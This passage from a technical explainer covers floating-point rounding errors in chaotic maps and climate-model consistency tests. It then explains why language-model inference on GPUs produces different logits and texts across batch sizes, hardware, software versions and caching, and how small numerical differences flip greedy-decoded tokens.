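Birkhoff's theorem connects this distribution to a single long trajectory. If the measure is ergodic, meaning that the system does not split into separate parts that trajectories never leave, almost every starting state gives the same long-run average. For example, almost every trajectory of 4x(1 − x) spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1. Two such trajectories visit any given region with the same long-run frequency even after they have completely separated, so a rounding error that moves the calculation from one to the other need not change the average.

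The theorem's weak point is that it covers only "almost every" state. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, point out that the numbers a computer can store make up a vanishingly small part of all possible states. The theorem would still hold if every state a computer can store were an exception. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) notes that nobody has fully explained why computed trajectories so often behave like typical ones.

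### A map that collapses to zero

The clearest exception is the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number and discards the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and drops the digit that crosses the point. Starting from 0.8125, or 0.1101 in binary, the map gives

0.1101 → 0.101 → 0.01 → 0.1 → 0,

and then stays at zero forever.

Every floating-point number has a finite number of binary digits, so every computed trajectory ends at zero. A starting value between 1/2 and 1 reaches zero within as many steps as the format has significant bits. Smaller values can take longer because of the zeros before their significant digits, and the smallest positive FP32 number needs 149 steps. Almost every exact trajectory spreads evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2, but the computed long-run average is 0.

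No rounding happens after the starting value is stored, so the computed trajectory is an exact trajectory from that value and is its own shadow. Boghosian and colleagues stress that the shadowing lemma holds here but guarantees nothing about averages.

This collapse depends on the match between the map and binary arithmetic. Replacing mod 1 with mod 1 − 10⁻⁶, as *Ergodic Sensitivity Analysis of One-Dimensional Chaotic Maps* (2020) suggests, avoids it. *When Chaos Meets Computers* found the same failure in the closely related tent map, even at high precision, but cautions that the result does not directly extend to most other chaotic systems.

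### Averages that are wrong but look plausible

Boghosian and colleagues studied the more general map x → βx mod 1. When β is not a whole number, the computed trajectory does not simply go to zero, so a wrong average is harder to notice.

They worked out the best result that FP32 could possibly give. There are about a billion FP32 numbers between 0 and 1, few enough to follow every one. Each eventually enters a repeating cycle. Boghosian and colleagues found all the cycles, calculated the chance that a random start leads to each, and combined the averages over the cycles accordingly. This is the answer from infinitely many runs of infinite length, so any remaining error comes from the arithmetic and not from too little data. They compared it with the exact averages of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰⁰:

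| β | Largest relative error, roughly |
|---|---|
| 5/4 | 2.5% |
| 4/3 | 14% |
| 3/2 | 7.5% |

The cycles were surprisingly short. For β = 3/2 there were only ten, and the longest had 11,050 states. When β was an odd integer, the cycles were much longer and the errors much smaller, though the errors were still about a hundred times larger than expected from rounding alone. Setting β to an even integer produced the same collapse as in the doubling map.

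Boghosian and colleagues concluded that higher precision would not fix the problem. For even β, this follows from how the digits shift. For fractional β, they inferred it from the pattern of cycles in FP32 and did not repeat the calculation in FP64.

Ah-Weng and Coveney later varied the precision from 1 to 24 bits on four maps, including the doubling map and 4x(1 − x). They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the computed distribution into the correct one. For 4x(1 − x) with ordinary rounding they found:

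| Significant bits | Steps before a correct starting distribution is off by 0.01 | Smallest error from a uniform start | Step at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 381 | 0.00048 | 95 |
| 11 | 12 | 0.0047 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.031 | 4 |

In the last two columns, the error first falls as the starting values spread towards the correct distribution, then rises because rounding merges trajectories that should remain separate. With 24 bits, fewer than a million of the original states, which numbered about a billion, are still reachable after 100 steps. The error eventually settles at 0.097, about 200 times its lowest value. Averaging many short runs can therefore give a better answer than one very long run.

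Extra precision usually reduced the final error, but for this map the error rose from 0.016 with 23 bits to 0.097 with 24. Ah-Weng and Coveney also tried stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. When β was the golden ratio (about 1.618), the final error with stochastic rounding was 165 times smaller than with ordinary rounding at 24 bits, but 2.4 times larger at 11 bits.

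These maps all act on a single number, and researchers disagree about what they imply for larger simulations. Boghosian and colleagues expect complex systems to behave even worse. Ah-Weng and Coveney note that reduced precision has worked well in weather and climate models, perhaps because a system with many variables has many more states and takes far longer to repeat. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* also describes the cycles in FP64 as very long. The good results in practice are evidence that averages don't fail in general, but nobody can check every state of a climate model as Boghosian and colleagues did for a single number.

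### Averages that change with time

Liao's group found a different kind of error in systems that have not yet settled into a steady distribution. Li and Liao simulated a heated fluid using three equations similar to Lorenz's. They made 2,000 runs from starting states that differed at random by about 10⁻³⁰, to represent the random motion of molecules. With 90-digit arithmetic, the average of one variable across the runs kept changing until about time 7 and then levelled off.

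They then added random errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ at every step to imitate FP64. The average levelled off at a time of about 3.5, when it should have levelled off at about 7. It was wrong between those times, and after 7 the two calculations agreed.

The horizon formula accounts for most of this. If a spread of 10⁻³⁰ takes 7 time units to grow to full size, a spread of 10⁻¹⁶ should take about 7 × 16/30, or 3.7 units. The imitation rounding errors were far larger than the differences between the starting states, so they made the runs separate too early. If the starting states had differed by much more than 10⁻¹⁶, rounding would have had little effect on the timing.

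Li and Liao obtained similar results with truncation error in models of five and seven equations. They suggest that simulations of turbulence may also give wrong averages while a flow is still developing, but these small models do not establish that. Their results support the usual practice for steady averages, since the calculations agreed once the system had settled.

### How climate modellers check a new machine

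Climate modellers face this problem whenever they move a program to a new computer. Rounding differences from a new processor or compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can produce completely different weather, so modellers do not expect bitwise identical output. They need to know whether the climate, the long-run pattern of the weather, is still the same.

For the Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate model, the traditional check was to simulate several centuries on the new machine and have an experienced scientist compare the results with those from a trusted one. In 2015 Allison Baker of the National Center for Atmospheric Research and colleagues replaced this with a statistical test, the ensemble consistency test. An ensemble is a set of runs of the same model. The original version works as follows:

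1. On a trusted machine, run the model 151 times for one simulated year. Change the starting temperatures in each run by a random amount of about 10⁻¹⁴.
2. For each run, average about 120 output variables, such as cloud cover and wind, over the whole globe and the whole year.
3. Put the variables on a common scale and combine them into 50 uncorrelated scores, using a method called principal component analysis. This avoids counting the same change several times when variables rise and fall together.
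4. Run the model three times on the new machine, again with tiny changes to the starting temperatures, and calculate the same 50 scores.
5. Mark a score as failed in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average.
6. Reject the new machine if at least three scores each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The tiny temperature changes grow in the same way as rounding differences, so the ensemble shows how much the yearly averages vary when nothing important has changed.

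The last step allows for chance failures. A score falls outside two standard deviations about 5% of the time by chance, so a good run fails two or three of its 50 scores on average. The chance that a given score fails in at least two of three runs is about 0.7%. If the scores are independent, three or more will fail that often in roughly one test in 200.

The test's result depends on which runs make up the ensemble. In 2016 Daniel Milroy, Baker and colleagues made small changes to the code that should not have affected the climate, and found that the original ensemble varied too little to represent the differences these changes caused. They recommended including runs from several compilers. In 2018 they introduced a much faster version that compares the model after only nine time steps, less than five hours of simulated weather. Passing either version does not prove that two machines give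 the same climate in every respect, because the test uses global averages and could miss regional errors that cancel out.

### Reproducing a path and reproducing a distribution

Two runs reproduce a path if they pass through the same states in the same order. In the strictest case the states are bitwise identical, and comparing the two runs once is enough to check this. Even if no two runs match, two machines can still reproduce a distribution, which means that their runs vary in the same way around the same averages. Checking this for a climate model or a benchmark takes repeated runs, because variation can't be measured from a single result.

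Bitwise reproducibility and correct long-run statistics don't guarantee each other. The doubling map gives bitwise identical results on any machine that follows the floating-point standard, yet the computed long-run distribution is wrong on all of them. A climate model can produce different weather on every machine and still give the same long-term climate statistics.

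## Why does the same model compute different numbers on different GPUs and batches?

A language model can produce different logits for the same prompt, even on the same machine. The logits differ because the order of addition on a GPU depends on how the software divides up the work.

### How a GPU splits a sum

A large GPU has more than a hundred cores that work at the same time. A kernel is a program that runs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. If a kernel gave a sum of 4,096 terms to a single core, the other cores might be idle. It can instead split the sum into pieces, have each core add one piece, and then add the partial totals. NVIDIA describes several layers of this splitting in one of its libraries. Single threads add a few numbers each, groups of threads combine their results, larger blocks combine those, and a second kernel adds the block totals.

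How a kernel splits a sum determines the order in which the numbers are added, called the reduction order. In a format with three significant digits, this order can change the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. One core adding from left to right first gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens with each remaining 0.4, so the total is 100. With two cores, the first adds 100 and 0.4, which rounds to 100, and the second adds the other two numbers to get 0.8. Combining these results gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

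In practice the differences start out smaller. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that kernels for BF16 models commonly keep their running totals in FP32. But the model usually stores the final total in BF16. Suppose two reduction orders give FP32 totals that differ by one unit in the last place. BF16 numbers are 65,536 times further apart, so about one such pair in 65,536 straddles a rounding boundary and ends up a whole BF16 step apart. At that rate, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, which computes at least 131,072 layer outputs for every token, would have about two of them change.

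### Where batch size changes the order

A server runs many requests through the model together so it can load each weight once and use it for all of them. The batch layout is the set of requests in a batch and how the software groups them. In exact arithmetic, the other requests normally wouldn't change an answer. With rounding, they can, because the number of tokens in the batch affects how kernels split their sums.

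Normalisation is the simplest case. A common form, RMSNorm, divides each token's numbers by their root mean square, which requires adding up their squares. Thinking Machines explains that with a large batch, the kernel can give each token to one core, which computes the whole sum. With only a few tokens, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each token's sum among several cores. The squares are then added in a different order than in a large batch.

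In a matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. The output has one row for each token in the batch. For a layer with 4,096 outputs and tiles of 128 by 128, a batch of 1,024 tokens makes 256 tiles, but a batch of 8 tokens makes only 32. To keep more cores busy with a small batch, the kernel can also split each dot product into pieces. This method is called split-K because K is the usual symbol for the length of the dot product.

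Tile size can change the result even without split-K. Modern GPUs multiply small blocks of numbers on circuits called tensor cores. These have separate instructions for different block sizes, and each instruction may add numbers in a different order. A large block wastes work on a small batch, so the software switches to a smaller one. For a single token, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

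Horace He demonstrated the effect in an article for Thinking Machines, using a matrix of 2,048 rows. He multiplied the whole matrix by another, then multiplied the first row on its own, and compared the two results for that row. The largest difference was 1,669.25, whereas in exact arithmetic it would be zero. The difference is unusually large because the products in each sum reach a million in size and largely cancel, so the rounding errors are big compared with the result.

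For every earlier token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and attention computes a weighted sum of the stored values for each new token. When the model generates text, each request adds only one new token at a time, so there is little to divide among the cores except the stored context. Dividing that context is called split-KV. For example, 1,000 stored tokens can be split into four pieces of 250 or two pieces of 500.

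The number of pieces a kernel splits its work into often depends on the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true of *FlashAttention-3*, a widely used attention kernel, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows example kernel code that uses the batch size to help set the number of pieces.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) and *CoRun* (2026) classify common operations by two properties. A batch-invariant operation produces the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. A position-invariant operation produces the same bits for a request wherever it sits in a batch of fixed size.

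| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library | No | Yes |
| RMSNorm, as usually run | No | Yes |
| Attention without split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| Attention with split-KV | No | No |

For matrix multiplication and RMSNorm, then, the number of tokens in the batch matters but their content and position do not.

### Why random thread timing is mostly the wrong explanation

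People often attribute varying answers to the thousands of threads a GPU runs at once, which finish in an unpredictable order that changes the sum. This can happen with an operation called an atomic add, in which each core adds its partial total to a shared result as soon as that total is ready. NVIDIA's library offers a fast mode that works this way, and its results can change slightly from one run to the next.

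He argues that this doesn't happen when a language model generates text, because a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. Large batches give the cores enough separate sums to work on, and when a kernel splits a sum, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed. As a test, He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was bitwise identical to the first.

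The same requests in the same batches therefore produce the same logits. But each user controls only their own request. If other people send more or fewer requests, the batch size changes, the kernels split their sums differently, and the user's logits change. The server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but its answers look random to each user. He notes that this would also happen on CPUs and Google's TPUs.

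To see how much answers vary, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After He switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

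That last result alone cannot rule out thread timing as a cause, since the new kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in the old ones. The repeated matrix multiplication is better evidence, though it covers only one operation. Gond and colleagues agree that forward-pass kernels do not use atomic reductions, while *God Does Not Play Dice* calls such reductions uncommon. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that classic split-K kernels do combine their pieces with atomic adds. Whether thread timing matters therefore depends on which kernels a server uses.

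A larger experiment confirms that changing the load alone can change a model's answers. Xin and colleagues ran two models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark with greedy decoding, sending 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all at once. The text changed between loads on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, though the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. In a deterministic mode that fixes the choice of kernels, no text changed.

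Researchers who run a model on their own machine can have the same problem, because the software may batch requests differently each time. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, does not guarantee reproducible results by default, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility*. Users who submit all their requests in advance can make the batching deterministic. For a live server, the only option the page gives is batch invariance.

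### Number of GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs. The usual way to split a model across GPUs within one machine is tensor parallelism, which cuts each layer's weight matrices into parts and puts one on each GPU. Zhang and colleagues explain that the direction of the cut affects the numbers the model computes.

The software splits some matrices across GPUs by output. Each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, so the reduction order does not change. The software splits other matrices along the sum, so each GPU adds only some of the terms. If a sum has 4,096 terms, each of two GPUs adds 2,048, and each of four GPUs adds 1,024. The GPUs then add their partial totals in a step called an all-reduce. Changing the number of GPUs therefore regroups the sum, much as split-K does within one GPU. In the models Zhang and colleagues describe, an all-reduce happens twice per layer,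 at the end of attention and at the end of the feed-forward block that follows.

Other ways of using several GPUs are safer. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds whole layers and passes its results to the next GPU, so no sum is split across GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and handles some of the requests, so adding GPUs only changes the batch size.

Zhang and colleagues sampled with a fixed seed in 12 runtime configurations, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 distinct outputs per question, which means every configuration produced a different output. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87. It fell to 1 only when the researchers also fixed the order of addition across GPUs.

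The batch-invariant kernels removed the effect of batch size on one or two GPUs but not on four or eight. That allows at most one output for each of the first two settings and three for each of the others, or eight in total, which is consistent with the figure of 7.87. Batch size probably still matters on four or eight GPUs because their partial totals can be added in different orders, which can change the rounded result. Two partial totals have only one possible sum, since a + b equals b + a even in floating point.

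The number of GPUs stays fixed while a server runs, so it affects results only between setups. The all-reduce can also vary from run to run. Xin and colleagues found that the software chooses an all-reduce method based on how much data the batch sends. In one common method, the ring, the order of addition also depends on where a number sits in the data. *CoRun* lists the ring as sensitive to position, as do Gond and colleagues.

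### GPU type

Besides splitting sums differently, libraries choose different kernels for different types of GPU, often with an autotuner, which times several versions and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuning search on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. It chose the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine sizes because versions with nearly equal speeds switched order in the timings. A server that tunes itself at startup could therefore produce different bits after a restart.

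GPUs also differ in the arithmetic itself. Tensor cores do not follow the IEEE standard when they add, and NVIDIA has not officially documented how they round or how many extra bits they keep, a number that varies between generations. Software may also run a calculation labelled FP32 in TF32, a reduced format that keeps the exponent range of FP32 but stores only 10 fraction bits. NVIDIA warns that the same library function with the same inputs may not return identical bits on GPUs with different architectures.

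Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks with greedy decoding in BF16. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least one of three pairs of GPU types. On a single type of GPU, up to 25% of pairs of runs differed, which they attribute to changes in the batch. The two measures are not directly comparable, because the first counts a problem if any of the three pairs differs.

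Cooper and colleagues also tested seven matrix multiplications in FP32 arithmetic, and none gave identical bits on all three GPU types. Where two types disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five parts in a million of the size of the output.

### Library version

A software update can replace a kernel even when the model and GPU stay the same. The NVIDIA developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes the cuBLAS documentation, in which NVIDIA guarantees the same bits on every run with a given version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. The guarantee doesn't extend across versions. Even with the right settings, vLLM guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and with the same vLLM version.

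The same model can compute different numbers on two setups that use different library versions. To someone who uses the model through a company's service, this difference can look like run-to-run variation, because the company may update its software between requests without announcing it.

### Stored prompts and prompts read in pieces

A server first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Many servers use prefix caching, which keeps the keys and values from earlier requests and reuses them when a new prompt starts with the same text. Some split long prompts into chunks so that they don't hold up other requests.

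Both can change the reduction order in attention. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32 and handles stored and new keys separately, as one of vLLM's attention kernels does. Horace He gives the example of 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones, which need three blocks and two blocks, or five in total. If the same 128 tokens arrive together with nothing stored, they need only four blocks, so the additions are grouped differently.

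The result then depends on earlier traffic as well as current load. On a server with prefix caching, the cache may be empty during the first pass over a benchmark and already hold the shared instructions during the second. Chunk boundaries can also move, depending on which other requests are waiting. These differences can arise between runs even on a machine that handles only one request at a time.

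### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every expert and selects the highest-scoring ones. A tiny change in the scores can change the selection. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one calculation and to experts 2 and 8 in another. Expert 8 has different weights from expert 7, so the change in the token's numbers can be far larger than the rounding difference that caused it. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the same effect amplifying numerical differences between the software used to train a model and the software used to run it.

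This kind of router selects the same experts whenever the scores are bitwise identical. The selection varies from run to run when batch size or caching changes the scores, and between setups when different hardware changes them.

Some routing methods make a token's output depend on the other tokens in the batch, even in exact arithmetic. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) studies a limit on how many tokens each expert processes, set at a multiple of the average number per expert. If 64 tokens go to eight experts, one expert each, the average is 8, and a multiple of 1.5 gives a limit of 12. When 15 tokens are routed to the same expert, it leaves three unprocessed. Under one rule these are the last three, so whether an expert processes a token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes another method, in which each expert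 selects a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch.

Models differ in whether they use such limits. The Feynman experiment by He used a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers became identical once the kernels were batch-invariant, so competition for places did not affect that test. A similar dependence can arise with 8-bit formats. Software often rescales numbers to fit the narrow range of these formats, and Xin and colleagues warn that some systems compute one scale for the whole batch. A very large number in one request can then change how the system rounds the numbers in another. Effects like these vary from run to run and depend on how many other requests there are and what they contain.

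### Rounding differences and faults

Up to this point, the differences from rounding have come from valid ways of doing the same calculation. A fault is a calculation that is wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained why some of Claude's answers had become worse in August and early September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults:

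- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% during the worst hour, on 31 August.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
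- **A compiler bug.** A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had moved some operations to FP32, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. This otherwise harmless rounding difference caused a fault because the program relied on the two calculations agreeing exactly. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding.

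Faults and rounding can both make results depend on batch size, as the compiler bug did. A better way to tell them apart is to feed the same tokens to the suspect system and a more precise reference, then compare the logits. Rounding differences should be small and shrink as precision increases, whereas a fault can persist. When Cooper and colleagues moved most of their calculation to FP32, the share of problems that differed between GPU types fell from 31–100% to at most 0.51%. Anthropic's engineers isolated the compiler bug with a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU.

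The first token that differs can also help show whether ordinary rounding caused the difference. Rounding can swap the order of two tokens with nearly equal logits, such as the start of "Queens" and the start of "New York City", but it is very unlikely to make a Thai greeting the most probable continuation of an English sentence.

Benchmark scores are a weaker test. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. A software update can also change results for either reason. For example, NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 12.9 Update 2* fixed errors that could make certain cuBLAS matrix multiplications return incorrect results, so if results changed after that update, the change might be a correction.

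Different inputs can look like a hardware or software problem, so they are worth ruling out first. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of them appeared to differ between GPUs when they would otherwise have matched.

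## How does a tiny numerical difference become a different text?

A different kernel or batch layout may change one number in an early layer by a single rounding step. This affects the text only if the change carries through the remaining layers and shifts the logits enough that a different token has the highest logit. Most changes don't, because the highest logit usually exceeds the second highest by much more than rounding can shift it.

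### One difference on its way through the layers

Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers representing a token comes out one BF16 step higher in a second run. The next matrix multiplication uses this number in all its sums, so nearly every output changes slightly. Rounding the outputs to BF16 removes most of these changes, but an output close to a rounding boundary moves by a full step. Each layer also adds its result to the numbers it received, so the original difference passes to the next layer too.

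Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, split the error of a single operation into two parts. If f is the operation, x its input, u the rounding unit and L the largest factor by which f can stretch a small difference, then, ignoring much smaller terms,

error in f(x) ≤ L × u × |x| + u × |f(x)|.

The first part is the input's rounding error, amplified by the operation, and the second comes from rounding the result. Higher precision reduces both parts by making u smaller, but it does not change L, which depends on the trained model. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) chains such bounds through a whole model.

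Such bounds describe the worst case. If each of 32 layers doubled a difference, it would end up about four billion times larger. Measured errors are much smaller. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding bugs in training software, tracked rounding errors through 128 layers and found that they stayed within a small multiple of the format's precision, relative to the numbers themselves.

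*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, a small 22-layer model. The final multiplication, which turns the last layer's output into logits, increased the overall difference between the runs from 0.92 to 4.63. Spread over 32,000 possible tokens, that is about 0.026 per logit.

All of this growth happens within a single forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. A weather model instead applies the same rule repeatedly and can keep amplifying a difference for as long as the simulation runs.

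### Plateaus and jumps

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied changes so small that the number format can barely register them. They used two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32, and repeated some measurements in BF16 and FP64. They added a change of size ε, in a direction v, to the numbers that represent the prompt. They then measured the effect on the final hidden state f, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. The directional condition number is

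κ = |f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε.

A value of 100 means that the output changed 100 times as much as the input.

When Islam and colleagues increased ε in tiny steps, most steps left the output unchanged, so the median change in output per unit of input was exactly 0. A few steps made the output jump, which raised the mean to between 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

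These means are large mainly because the steps are so small. A jump of 0.0001 after a step of 10⁻¹⁰ counts as a millionfold amplification, but 0.0001 is a small change. The largest drift Islam and colleagues report over a whole series of steps is about 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the difference between the two highest logits stayed the same to four decimal places.

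They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Size of the change | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Below a threshold that depends on the input | None: rounding removes the change, and the output is bitwise identical |
| Chaotic | Above the threshold but still tiny | Rounding errors determine the result, and the direction of the change hardly matters |
| Signal-dominated | Large, such as 0.1 | The output follows the model's real sensitivity to its input |

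For one prompt in FP32, the threshold averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. It was similar in all 4,096 directions tested, although in exact arithmetic the model would amplify a difference 615-fold in the most sensitive direction and hardly at all in the least sensitive. The regimes begin at larger changes in BF16 than in FP32, and at smaller ones in FP64.

An averaging experiment supports the view that rounding causes the extreme values. In the most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave a condition number above 900. When Islam and colleagues added small random noise and averaged 100 forward passes, it fell to about 600, close to the exact value of 615. The rounding explanation also makes their results compatible with those of *TTrace*, because a change far below the format's resolution can grow by a huge factor and still end up no larger than ordinary rounding error.

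Such jumps matter most when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until the top two logits were nearly equal. They then computed the winning token at about 40,000 points on a square grid of changes to that input, none larger than 10⁻⁸ along either axis. The winning token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 separate patches. A single straight boundary would separate at most about 0.5% of the pairs. Because the researchers created the tie deliberately, the 16% does not estimate how often tokens change in ordinary text.

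### Why some probabilities move and others do not

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities change with ordinary changes of batch and hardware. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on four types of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, with batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They made 50 runs in each setting, each time batching a test question with other questions picked at random. They compared runs only up to the first divergence, so all runs had the same context.

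The logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The variation in probabilities was much the same for every model and processor.

The slope of the softmax function explains this. If one token's logit z changes while the others stay fixed, its probability p changes at the rate

dp/dz = p(1 − p).

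A shift of 0.1 in the logit therefore has these effects:

| Probability | Slope | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.001 |

Most token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues found that even among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities were below 0.1, often because one token had nearly all the probability. This happens, for example, when the next token only completes a word.

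When sampling with a fixed seed, a change in the probabilities can directly change which token is selected. In the textbook example, if rounding moves the boundary between "all" and "the" from 0.44 to 0.45, a draw of 0.445 selects "all" instead of "the". The chance that this shift changes the token equals the distance the boundary moved, here 1%.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found almost no such effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The typical noise changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics. Fu and colleagues used a different test, in which they kept changing the other questions in the batch and measured the spread over 50 runs.

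### The logit gap

With greedy decoding, a change in probability has no effect unless it changes which token ranks first. The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits at one step. Du and colleagues state that a token flips exactly when another token's logit rises, relative to the original top token's, by more than the initial difference between them.

In BF16, logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the top two logits are 20.125 and 20.0, they swap order when the first falls one step and the second rises one step. If they are 26 and 20, closing the gap takes 48 steps.

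Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama in BF16 and FP16, then compared the steps where the two runs chose different tokens with similar steps where they agreed. The layers had accumulated about the same error in both groups, but the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the runs diverged and 5.9 where they agreed. In 30 of the 59 answers that diverged, the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the step where the runs split.

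Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found the same pattern when they changed only the batch. In one FP16 test of 32,640 steps, all 62 flips occurred among the 1,405 steps with a gap below 0.05.

### The chance of a token flip at each step

These findings lead to a simple estimate. Let G be the logit gap in one run and G + D the gap in the other. The second token overtakes the first if G + D is negative.

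Let g(0) be the density of gaps near zero. This means that, for a small width w, the share of steps with a gap below w is about g(0) × w. Now take all the steps at which the noise has size d:

1. If the noise is symmetric about zero, it narrows the gap at half of these steps.
2. Narrowing the gap by d causes a flip only if the gap was smaller than d, which is true of a share g(0) × d.
3. The chance of a flip at these steps is therefore g(0) × d/2.

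Averaging over all sizes of noise gives

chance of a token flip ≈ g(0) × E|D| / 2,

where E|D| is the average size of the noise.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) derives the same formula for a different kind of disturbance, such as storing a model's weights with fewer bits. On five collections of text, the typical flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction. The noise narrowed the gap about half the time, as the formula assumes.

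Rounding noise from batching is usually smaller than the effect of compression, so it needs its own test. The formula makes flips proportional to the noise, which the precision experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty allows us to check. They ran the same text through Qwen2.5-0.5B alone and in a batch of 32:

| Format | Standard deviation of the noise in the gap | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|
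| BF16 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0 |

BF16 had 7.9 times as much noise as FP16 and 7.1 times as many flips. FP32 had about 1/870 as much noise as FP16, so the formula predicts 0.05 flips, and there were none.

The other factor, g(0), depends on the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the instruction-tuned version of the model to avoid small gaps. This didn't change the size of the rounding noise, but flips fell from 197 to 128 on the same questions. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

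### A worked example

For illustration, let g(0) = 0.05 and E|D| = 0.02. The chance of a flip is then 0.05 × 0.02/2 = 0.0005 per token. If this chance is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays identical is

(1 − 0.0005)ⁿ.

If a difference appears once in 2,000 tokens on average, 61% of 1,000-token answers and 0.7% of 10,000-token answers will be unchanged.

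Real BF16 systems can have much higher rates. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared batched runs of five models with a deterministic reference and found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps before the texts had diverged. Under the same assumptions, these rates give:

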